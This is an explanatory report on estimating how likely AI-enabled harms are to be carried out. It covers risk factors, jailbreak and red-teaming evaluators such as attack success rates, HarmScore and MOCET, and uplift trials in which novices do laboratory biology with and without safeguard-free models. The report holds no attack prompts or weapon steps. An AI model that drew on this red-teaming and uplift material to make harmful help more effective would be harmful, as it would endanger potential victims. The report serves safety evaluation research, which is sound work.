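# Estimating how likely AI-enabled harms are to be carried out

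## What is being estimated, and why it is hard to measure

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give answers that could help a person do harm, such as a convincing phishing email or advice on growing a dangerous virus. Developers train their models to refuse requests for such answers, and evaluators test how often the refusals fail. A failed refusal leads to harm only if someone wants to use the answer, tries to use it, and succeeds. A response's execution likelihood is the probability that harm occurs in the world given that response. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in a safety metric that multiplies this probability by the severity of the harm.

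Safety testing has mostly measured what models can do rather than how likely they are to be used for harm. For example, a developer records how many hacking exercises a model solves and adds safeguards once the score passes some threshold. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that capabilities are indicators of risk, not measures of it. A weaker model used by an active group of fraudsters could do more damage than a model that solves every exercise but is used only by students. Most of the difficulty is in estimating harm from capability, which takes knowledge about people as well as about the model.

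### Three quantities that share a name

People use "the risk" of a model for at least three different numbers.

The execution likelihood of a single response is the chance that it leads to harm, averaged over everyone who might plausibly receive it.

A deployed model's yearly expected harm depends on how many harmful responses it gives in a year, their execution likelihood, and how much damage each successful act does. A response with a tiny execution likelihood can still matter if the model gives it millions of times, or if one success would kill thousands.

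Uplift is how much access to the model changes either a person's chance of success or the expected harm. Some of the people who succeed with the model's help would have succeeded with a search engine instead, so an estimate of uplift has to subtract them.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Righetti (2025) of the policy institute GovAI, separates the last two quantities. It estimates the risk that individuals or very small groups engineer a virus and start an epidemic. Without AI help, it estimates a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic per year and 2,000 expected deaths. If future models coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody adds safeguards, the estimates rise to 1.0% and 14,000. Expected deaths are an average over possible futures, and in nearly every actual year the number would be zero. The yearly expected harm in the AI scenario is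 therefore 14,000 deaths, and the uplift is 12,000. Neither figure is an execution likelihood, because neither concerns a particular answer.

Confusing these quantities leads people to overstate or understate the model's effect. Reporting the total harm blames the model for crimes that would have happened anyway, while reporting only a small rise in each attacker's chance of success leaves out how many attackers there are. Developers' own rules can also leave the quantity undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' published safety policies, describes one developer whose thresholds depend on whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. The developer proposes controlled trials to measure the uplift but never specifies how much would count as material, so two people could agree on every result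 of such a trial and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### From an answer to a harm

Risk analysts usually break a harm into factors and estimate each one separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four for deliberate misuse: the number of people who carry out a type of attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. For a single response the chain starts with the person who reads it. That person has harmful intent or does not, attempts the act or does not, and succeeds or fails, and a success does some amount of damage. In symbols:

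execution likelihood = P(intent) × P(attempt, given intent) × P(success, given attempt)

yearly expected harm = harmful responses per year × execution likelihood × damage per success

uplift in expected harm = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

In this invented example, a model gives 1,000,000 harmful responses, each to a different person. One in 1,000 reaches someone with harmful intent, and 10% of those people attempt the act. With the model, 6% of attempts succeed, compared with the 5% that would succeed using only other sources.

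| Invented example | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| People with harmful intent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6% | 5% |
| Harms | 6 | 5 |

The million responses lead, on average, to 6 harms. Five would have happened anyway, so 1 is due to the model.

The execution likelihood is therefore 6 in a million, or 0.0006%. The same table gives much higher probabilities for narrower groups. The chance that harm follows is 0.6% among people with intent and 6% among those who make an attempt. An expert asked "how likely is it that someone carries this out?" may well picture a determined attacker and reply 6%. If the evaluator then records 6% as the chance for any response, the estimate will be 10,000 times too high, an error far larger than any other uncertainty in the calculation.

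If the model in this example gives 20 million such responses a year and each success costs its victim $50,000, the yearly total is 120 harms and $6 million in damage, of which 20 harms and $1 million are due to the model.

The first two links, intent and attempt, depend on who is asking, so they can't be determined from the text of the response. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave, gives a hypothetical example in which 1,000 different users ask which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or worried about safety, and a few may mean harm. Claude's choice of answer is therefore closer to a policy for all of them than to a decision about one. The document also says that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only 1 in 1,000 users, or 1 in 1 million, could use them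 to harm others. It lists the probability of harm, its severity and the model's counterfactual impact as separate considerations.

The request itself carries some evidence about intent. In another of Anthropic's examples, one user asks how to whittle a knife and another asks how to whittle a knife "so that I can kill my sister". The same woodworking advice could answer both requests, but its execution likelihood would be very different. In the invented example, increasing the share of readers with intent from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises the harms from 6 to 60 per million, even though the response is the same.

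Whether someone with intent makes an attempt depends on money, equipment, patience and fear of arrest, which also vary between people. Righetti estimates that, among people able to make a virus, about 0.3 per million of those with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try in a given year, compared with a tenth of that rate for those with only a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject. Researchers could not find this difference by studying a model's answers.

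Uplift is also hard to measure because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the success rate without the model were 4% instead of 5%, the example would still have 6 harms, but the model would have caused 2 of them, and if the rate were 6%, it would have caused none. A trial would need roughly 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 6% at the usual level of statistical significance.

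The example also holds the number of attempts fixed, which understates the harm the model adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies full risk models to cybercrime, distinguishes three effects: a higher chance of success, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack bigger, better-defended victims. Suppose that without the model only 8% of people with intent would have made an attempt. Then 80 attempts at a 5% success rate give 4 harms, and the number of harms due to the model doubles from 1 to 2, although neither success rate has changed. These effects probably occur together, since an easier crime is also more tempting. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

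Measuring uplift also requires defining "without the model", because the alternative might be a search engine, last year's model or a competitor's chatbot. A model has zero uplift over a competitor that gives the same help, even if the two together have made the crime much easier than it was before either existed.

### Scoring a probability

Nobody can tell whether "6 in a million" was right by watching what happens after one response, but forecasters have standard ways to score a collection of probabilities.

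Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 events and about 20 of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at 10%. Calibration is valuable, but a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

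The Brier score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome of each yes-or-no event, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happens, the squared differences are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and the score is their average, about 0.047. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is zero, and a person who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Because the differences are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they really believe, without exaggeration or false caution.

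Most good forecasts start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among comparable cases. If 3 of 150 known attempts at some crime succeeded, the base rate of success is 2%. That rate depends on which cases are considered comparable. It falls if plots that never got beyond talk are included as attempts, and rises if only people who had already bought the equipment are counted. Murray and colleagues rely heavily on base rates and past cases to estimate each factor as it would be without AI, and only then ask how much a model changes it.

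A single number doesn't show how thin the evidence behind it is, so careful estimates include an interval. A 90% interval is well calibrated if intervals like it contain the true value about nine times in ten. Righetti's interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI help runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a seventyfold range. Ranges this wide arise easily when an estimate multiplies several uncertain factors. If four factors are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, and their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine. If the errors are all in the same direction, perhaps because the same optimistic expert supplied all four factors, the product can be off by a factor of 81.

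### Why there are so few outcomes

All of these scores need outcomes, and there are very few for the harms that worry people most. Aviation also deals with extremely rare events. Murray and colleagues cite the American regulator's requirement that failures which would prevent continued safe flight occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. But engineers can test the parts separately, thousands of times, and airlines log an enormous number of flights.

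Nobody has comparable data for bioterrorism. If the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker is 0.15%, the chance of seeing none in ten years is 98.5%. If the yearly chance is 1.0%, the chance of seeing none is still 90%. A decade without such an epidemic would therefore barely help anyone choose between the two figures, although one is nearly seven times the other. Rejecting the 1% figure by the usual statistical standard would take about 300 years without one. Righetti reports that JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, also worries that checking predictions of rare events against the past yields little information.

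Unlike equipment failures, these acts are also deliberate. Attackers choose their targets, copy methods that worked and drop those that police have learned to spot. That alone may make last year's frequency a poor guide to next year's. Attackers also hide their failures, so even when the successes are on record, nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts were made.

AI models are also new, and Murray and colleagues describe a shortage of data on realised harms that can be linked directly to their use, which makes any estimate of the risk hard to validate. They make an exception for biological weapons, because the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound. Common crimes such as phishing have plenty of victims to count, but researchers lack information on which attacks involved AI and whether those attacks would have failed without it. Researchers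 also cannot fill the gap with experiments that end in real harm, so they have to measure a proxy outcome, such as success at a harmless laboratory task. Someone must then decide how much that success implies about the real harm.

Breaking the problem into factors does not remove the need for judgement, because there are no data for some factors and the data for others concern something slightly different. Righetti points to two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, who reached vastly different conclusions with similar models. A formula is useful for finding the factor on which such people disagree, but it cannot settle who is right.

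### What "defensible" means

An evaluator in this position cannot promise a correct probability, so it is more reasonable to ask for a defensible one. From here on, "defensible" has a specific meaning.

A defensible estimate must be of a defined quantity, with the harm, the users, the period and the comparison all specified. "The risk is 6%" specifies none of these. A well-defined estimate would be "Of a million responses of this kind, given to this population of users, about 6 lead to a completed fraud within a year, against 5 if the same people had only a search engine." This is well defined even if the numbers are inaccurate.

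Each factor also needs a source that a reader can trace. In the invented example, the two success rates might come from an experiment, and the share of users with intent from records of real conversations. The figure of 10% for those who make an attempt might come only from the opinions of five criminologists. That is acceptable if the evaluator reports it as opinion and gives the reasons for it, so that another criminologist can dispute that factor without rejecting the whole estimate.

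Evaluators need to state their uncertainty about each factor as a range and carry it through the calculation, so that the final estimate is also a range. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. They warn that the resulting ranges cover uncertainty about the average and not the full spread of outcomes, so the method probably understates the total risk where a few very large disasters cause much of the damage.

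The last requirement, some test against known outcomes, is the hardest to meet. The harm itself may be too rare to test anything, but other parts of the estimate may still be testable. An evaluator can ask the same experts questions with known answers and score their replies, or check the steps in the chain that happen often enough to count. Sometimes an evaluator can even check the total. Murray and colleagues observe that if a model of cybercrime risk predicts a tenfold rise in damage, and consistent yearly figures then show no effect, that is significant evidence against the model and a reason to re-examine its factors.

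## Scoring a model's response by how easily it could be acted on

The text of a model's response is the easiest evidence to collect about how likely a harm is to be carried out. A person or a second language model reads the response and scores how easily it could be acted on, so researchers don't have to recruit volunteers or wait for a crime to occur.

### What the usual scores record

Most safety tests report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to get a harmful answer that an evaluator counts as successful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found this measure in 66 of 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to provoke a model into harmful output. The simplest evaluators count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. By that rule, an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla counts as a successful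 attempt to generate fake news. Other evaluators are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text, or language models instructed to grade the answer.

The measured success rate depends considerably on the evaluator and the cutoff. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two models, to eight evaluators, and the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. With a single evaluator that graded harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only the top grade counted.

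Some newer evaluators also grade the quality of the response. StrongReject checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is, while JADES splits the harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers each. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators with human labels on two sets of responses. JADES did best, matching the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. So researchers can now measure fairly well whether a response gives the user what they asked for.

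That still doesn't measure whether harm would follow. One of Wan's team labelled responses by hand, using a written rule that counted instructions for a weapon as a success even if the steps would not work. This is reasonable in a test of refusals, but instructions that can't work have an execution likelihood close to zero.

A success rate also describes only the prompts that testers chose, which may look nothing like what users send, so it is not a probability of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety test sets in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3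 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, answered 2.2% of test requests about self-harm, and about 0.05% of real queries were requests of this kind, so roughly 1 in 100,000 queries would be a self-harm request that the model answers. This correction estimates how often people receive harmful answers, but not what they do with them.

### What people rate as harmful

In *SPEAK EASY*, Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025) tested which qualities make a response harmful. They took ten harmful questions with detailed answers and had GPT-4 rewrite each answer in 16 versions, one for each combination of four qualities being present or absent: actionability (clear steps that a person could follow), informativeness (relevant detail), coherence and conciseness. Twenty students then rated how much harm each version could do if an average person without special knowledge followed it.

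Informativeness had the most influence on the ratings, with a weight of 0.45 in the statistical model, followed by actionability at 0.11. Coherence and conciseness hardly mattered. It is a little surprising that detail counted for so much more than usable steps, but part of the reason may be that GPT-4's instructions described uninformative answers as vague and off-topic, and an off-topic answer is useless even if its steps are clear.

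Chan and colleagues built a metric called HarmScore from the two qualities that mattered, actionability and informativeness, each scored from 0 to 1. A refusal gets zero, and any other response gets the square root of their product, so an answer with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.6. They compared HarmScore with the judgements of 27 graduate students, who labelled 360 responses as harmful or not. The correlation was 0.726, almost the same as for an ordinary success rate judged by GPT-4o (0.723). HarmScore's correlation was 0.881 for chemical threats but only 0.424 for misinformation, probably because a finished fake article can do harm without giving the reader any steps to follow.

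These ratings record how dangerous a text looks to a reader. Chan and colleagues prioritize the relevance of the information over its correctness, so a recipe that is confident and detailed but wrong can score very high.

Expert raters may be better at spotting such a recipe, and they were stricter than a model judge in a study by Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026). *FUSE* scores answers about chemistry and biology out of 100, with up to 25 points each for completeness, ease of implementation, accessibility of the resources, and how far the content goes beyond public sources. Three specialists and the model judge scored the same 50 responses. The judge ranked them roughly as the specialists did (rank correlation 0.63), but its scores were 18.4 points higher on average, so Jin and colleagues use it only to compare models. They also multiply a model's average score by the share of requests it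 answers and call the result "expected harm", but they state that it is measured in rubric points per query and is not a probability of real harm.

### The Expected Harm metric

Chen and colleagues use the same name for a more ambitious metric, severity multiplied by execution likelihood. Unlike the other scores, it includes the step in which a user tries to act on the answer.

Execution cost serves as a proxy for the probability that a harm is carried out, on the assumption that the probability falls as the cost rises. The cost covers the expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved. OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b assigns it on a five-level scale, with an extra level of 0 for harmless requests.

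| Execution cost | Difficulty | Examples from the labelling instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trivial to very easy | Writing a threat, copying a phishing template |
| 2 | Easy to moderate | Setting up a phishing website, using ready-made hacking tools |
| 3 | Moderate to challenging | Creating custom malware, making methamphetamine |
| 4 | Very challenging | Finding unknown software flaws, making nerve agents |
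| 5 | Near-impossible | Developing biological weapons |

The same model grades severity from 1, for minor harms such as misleading someone, to 5, for threats to civilisation.

Chen and colleagues checked the cost labels against human labels on a sample of 115 requests. The model chose the same level as people 68% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is limited evidence of accuracy, because a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, came within one level 92% of the time but matched people exactly only 42% of the time.

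Chen and colleagues' main finding is that most of the harmful things users asked about were easy to do. They used automatic moderation tools to pick out unsafe requests from two large collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-4.8M, and then rated how difficult each would be to carry out. The average ratings were 1.35 and 1.13. Four widely used test sets had averages between 1.5 and 2.1, about 1.47 times as high. The models they tested also refused requests more reliably when the harm was harder to carry out. If these results hold generally, developers are testing and defending best against difficult crimes, which users ask about less often than easy ones.

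This is useful evidence about which requests to test, although the figure of 1.47 shouldn't be taken literally. If the scale had started at 2 instead of 1, the same labels would have given a ratio of about 1.26. The moderation tools may also have missed experts who phrase dangerous technical questions innocently, which would make the real requests look easier to act on than they are. The logs also don't show whether anyone acted on the answers. Finding that out would take records of actual misuse.

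### From a cost level to a probability

Chen and colleagues don't give a function for converting cost into probability, and they report no expected-harm totals. An evaluator who wants a number has to invent the function. Both invented curves below satisfy the paper's only condition, that probability falls as cost rises.

| Execution cost | Gentle curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
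| 2 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.0005% |

Suppose a scam message has cost 1 and severity 2, and an attack with ready-made hacking tools has cost 2 and severity 3. On the gentle curve, the scam scores 2 × 5% = 0.10 and the hacking attack scores 3 × 4% = 0.12, making the attack the bigger risk. On the steep curve, the scam still scores 0.10, but the hacking attack falls to 0.015. The ranking reverses even though the labels are the same and the two threats are only one cost level apart. The evaluator can't tell from the labels which curve is closer to the truth.

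The scale is ordinal, so its numbers rank the levels but don't measure the distance between them. Level 4 is harder than level 2, but not necessarily twice as hard. The severity scale has the same problem. If an evaluator uses its levels as ordinary numbers in a multiplication, the end of civilisation counts as five times as bad as misleading one person.

Many safety standards multiply a likelihood grade by an impact grade, and engineers have argued about this for years. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, criticised a draft standard for industrial cybersecurity that did so. He asked what B times C would mean if the levels had letters instead of numbers. He also showed that in a similar scheme two scenarios with equal scores can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a proof that scores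 built from ordinal grades can never be fully consistent with the underlying quantities.

The errors are worst when the most damaging events are also the least likely. A grid of grades can then reverse the true ranking and lead to worse decisions than choosing at random, according to *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*. Terrorism often has this pattern, and so do the threats that Chen and colleagues grade, since biological weapons are near the top of both scales.

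The cost label describes the request rather than the response, so a better conversion curve would not fix everything. The metric is defined as a probability given the response, but flawless and useless instructions get the same label if they answer the same question. The label also doesn't distinguish how hard the act is with the model's help from how hard it is without it, so it can't be used to calculate uplift.

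Scoring how easily a response could be acted on also leaves out intent. Stabbing a stranger takes only a kitchen knife and no training, yet almost nobody does it. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) studies a related problem, advice that harms the user who follows it, and shows how much the risk can depend on the user. Its raters see a description of the user before they grade the likelihood of harm from 1 to 7. Advice to take on major debt gets a 7, "virtually certain", for someone with no income. Evaluators of misuse would need similar descriptions of likely offenders, which they usually don't have.

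Finally, the label is a language model's estimate, and it differed from the human label on about a third of the sample. On the steep curve, an error of one level changes the probability tenfold. The human labels are estimates too, so even perfect agreement would show only that the model and the annotators rate difficulty the same way.

### A score in expected casualties

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, go further and produce a probability. Their method splits a model's instructions for making a chemical or biological weapon into steps and estimates the chance that each step succeeds. It multiplies these chances, so ten steps with a 90% chance each would give the whole procedure a 35% chance. A simulation repeats the process many times and weights each success by the average casualties in past attacks with the same agent.

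For sarin, a nerve agent, the estimated chance of success is 0.82%. Past attacks caused an average of 2,315 deaths and injuries, so the score is about 19 expected casualties per attempt. Kim and Potluri then multiply this score by 30, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, to get 568 casualties a year.

The method estimates the chance for each step indirectly. It converts the step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the 20 most similar items in a collection of exam-style questions, and uses the share that a model answered correctly. Kim and Potluri show that this procedure gives higher values to correct exam answers than to incorrect ones. This is evidence that it can predict exam results, but a person with poor equipment can fail at a step that any chemistry student could describe correctly.

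They also report that a variation of about 10% in the step probabilities changes the result by only about 1%. Their derivation covers the case where the steps vary around a correct average. If the average is wrong, the error compounds. For example, overestimating each of ten steps by 10% makes the final probability 2.6 times too high.

Two annotators with PhD-level training provided the only check on whole procedures by reading the instructions and estimating their chance of success. They gave 0.5% for sarin, close to the method's 0.82%, but 16.5% for anthrax, compared with the method's 1.18%. Using their anthrax figure would raise the estimate from 17.5 casualties a year to about 245. Kim and Potluri say that the score should be read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the two anthrax figures differ by more than that. Nobody knows which figure is more accurate, because the annotators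 were also guessing.

The other inputs are at least as doubtful. The sarin average comes from five attacks that killed at least 1,875 people in total. These must include attacks by governments, because the cult that released sarin in Japan in 1994 and 1995 killed only about 20 people. The method therefore assumes that a novice with a chatbot would do damage on the scale of a government attack. Multiplying by 30 also assumes that every mass murderer in the United States would try to make sarin. Together with the 0.82% chance of success, that implies a successful attack there about every four years.

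Even so, MOCET has an advantage over a cost label, because critics can dispute its factors one at a time.

### What a real conversion looks like

Computer security has a working example of the missing step, which is estimating how likely an attack is. For years, companies decided which software flaws to fix first by using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which grades a flaw's severity from its technical characteristics. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) points out that this grade does not measure the probability that anyone will use the flaw in an attack. The paper introduced a second score that uses a regression to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 12 months of its disclosure. The current version, described in *Ties at the Top* (2026), is updated daily and estimates the probability of exploitation over the next 30 days.

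Researchers can check the calibration of such a score against the flaws that attackers go on to exploit. The same approach could turn execution cost, HarmScore or a specialist's rubric into a probability, but it would need many responses, with records of whether the people who acted on them succeeded. For real weapons and fraud, researchers have to settle for proxy outcomes, which they get by giving people a model and observing what they can do on harmless tasks.

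## Trials that measure how much AI helps people with laboratory biology

An uplift trial gives one group of people an AI model and another group only other resources, such as the internet, then compares how well the two groups do the same task. The result informs estimates of how likely an attempt to cause harm is to succeed, which is one factor in whether a model's answer leads to harm. Much of this work is in biology, where the main fear is that a model could replace years of scientific training.

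### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first decide whose success they want to predict, then recruit participants who resemble those people. Biology trials usually recruit novices, meaning people with little or no laboratory experience.

The researchers then assign each person to a group at random. If participants could choose, the most motivated or technically able might all pick the model, and nobody could tell whether better results came from the model or from the people using it.

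Most trials let the comparison group use the ordinary internet, but researchers have to block the AI-written summaries that search engines now put above their results.

The proxy task might be to produce a harmless virus or to write an attack plan that nobody will carry out. Graders score the work without knowing which group produced it, so their expectations don't affect the scores. But participants always know whether they have a chatbot, and this may change how hard they try.

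Careful researchers pre-register a trial before it starts, recording the main outcome, the number of participants and the statistical test. A team that measured ten independent outcomes in a trial of a useless model would have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect, and without pre-registration it could report that one alone.

Papers can report the effect of AI as a difference or a ratio. Suppose 10% of the comparison group and 15% of the AI group succeed. The difference is 5 percentage points, or five extra successes per hundred people, and the ratio is 1.5. Some papers report an odds ratio, which divides the AI group's odds of success (15 to 85) by the comparison group's odds (10 to 90) and is about 1.59 here. The odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio when success is rare and much larger when success is common. For a rise from 50% to 75%, the ratio is still 1.5, but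 the odds ratio is 3.

### From attack plans to controlled trials

Researchers also study attackers through red-team exercises, in which small teams play the attackers and write a plan, and experts grade whether it could work. These exercises can show what a resourceful team can do with a model, but measuring how much the model helped requires a comparison group that works without it.

In an early study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research institute RAND asked small teams, 36 people in all, to plan biological attacks. Some teams had a language model and the others had only the internet. Experts graded the plans and found no significant difference between the groups. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one model scored slightly lower and teams with another scored slightly higher. The teams used the public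 versions of the models, which often refused to help.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 in the same year on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, who wrote answers about how to create a biological threat. The model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are old.

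Anthropic found a larger effect with newer models. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had only basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. People who had a Claude 4 model, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet group and made substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific background, so it released the model with stricter protections.

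*RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's 2026 safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores from a later trial on virology. The comparison group averaged 0.27, apparently out of 1, and people with the most capable version of the model averaged 0.68. A plan can score well on a rubric and still be unlikely to work, since plans written with Mythos Preview still contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

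Anthropic also ran a laboratory pilot in 2024 in which eight people carried out fairly basic procedures. It found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The company then co-sponsored a much larger laboratory study.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and about four-fifths were undergraduates. They received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing the study.

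All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group, using a public source of random numbers so that outsiders could check the assignment. Over eight weeks, the participants attended 39 four-hour sessions, working alone in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to find their own methods and choose their own materials.

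The internet group could use search engines, YouTube, scientific papers and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post questions. The AI group had all of this plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

The trial had five tasks. Micropipetting (accurately handling tiny volumes of liquid) was a warm-up. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The fifth task was to measure a quantity of RNA. The pre-registered main outcome was success at all three core tasks.

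Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled the two groups' samples together before anyone assessed them. Hong and colleagues lowered the passing standard for virus production after the laboratory work had ended, and they replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small counts. They made both changes before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favour either group.

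| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome. It did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The closest was cell culture, where chance alone would produce so large a lead 5.9% of the time. That difference passed the usual 5% threshold when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions (80% of the AI group succeeded, against 62.5% of the other group). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because dropping people after random assignment can unbalance the groups, and when several tasks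 are tested, at least one is fairly likely to pass the threshold by chance. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

People with AI also got further into the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because an early lead in a task can carry over into its later steps. In a statistical model that allowed for this, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96% for each task.

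### What nine completions can settle

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result is very imprecise. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling them. Two more completions would have put the AI group ahead, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

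The researchers had chosen the number of participants on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Outside forecasters also overestimated success, with median predictions of 12% and 27%, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. If AI had raised the success rate from the observed 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would have missed even a rise to about 17% about a quarter of the time.

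The AI group can do worse in a trial even if AI helps. Suppose the true success rates were 4% with the internet and 8% with AI. In trials of this size, the AI group would still do worse about 10% of the time by chance. If AI made no difference, it would do worse a little over 40% of the time. That result is therefore evidence against a doubling, because it is roughly four times as likely if AI makes no difference. Someone who was already fairly sure that AI helps could reasonably still think so.

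The trial rules out the very large effect, 21.6 percentage points, that its designers expected when they planned it. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 points in the internet group's favour to 6.9 points in the AI group's favour. A gain of a few points would be small for everyday skills, but it could matter for a catastrophic harm, because a rise from 1% to 3% would triple the number of successes.

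To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in people's skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. They ran this analysis after the main one was uninformative, so it carries less weight than a pre-registered result, but it uses far more of the data. AI most likely provides a modest benefit, though it may provide none.

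### Wrong advice in the notebooks

A natural explanation for the weak result is that lab work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot can't provide. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation by reviewing the participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a collaboration between the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND.

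In the cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them before doing any practical work. This choice requires only reasoning about sequences, so a good model should be able to help. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded at the task, so it looked as though 44 people had known what to do but failed at the practical work.

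According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four others used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was about 41%, compared with 21% based on the original data.

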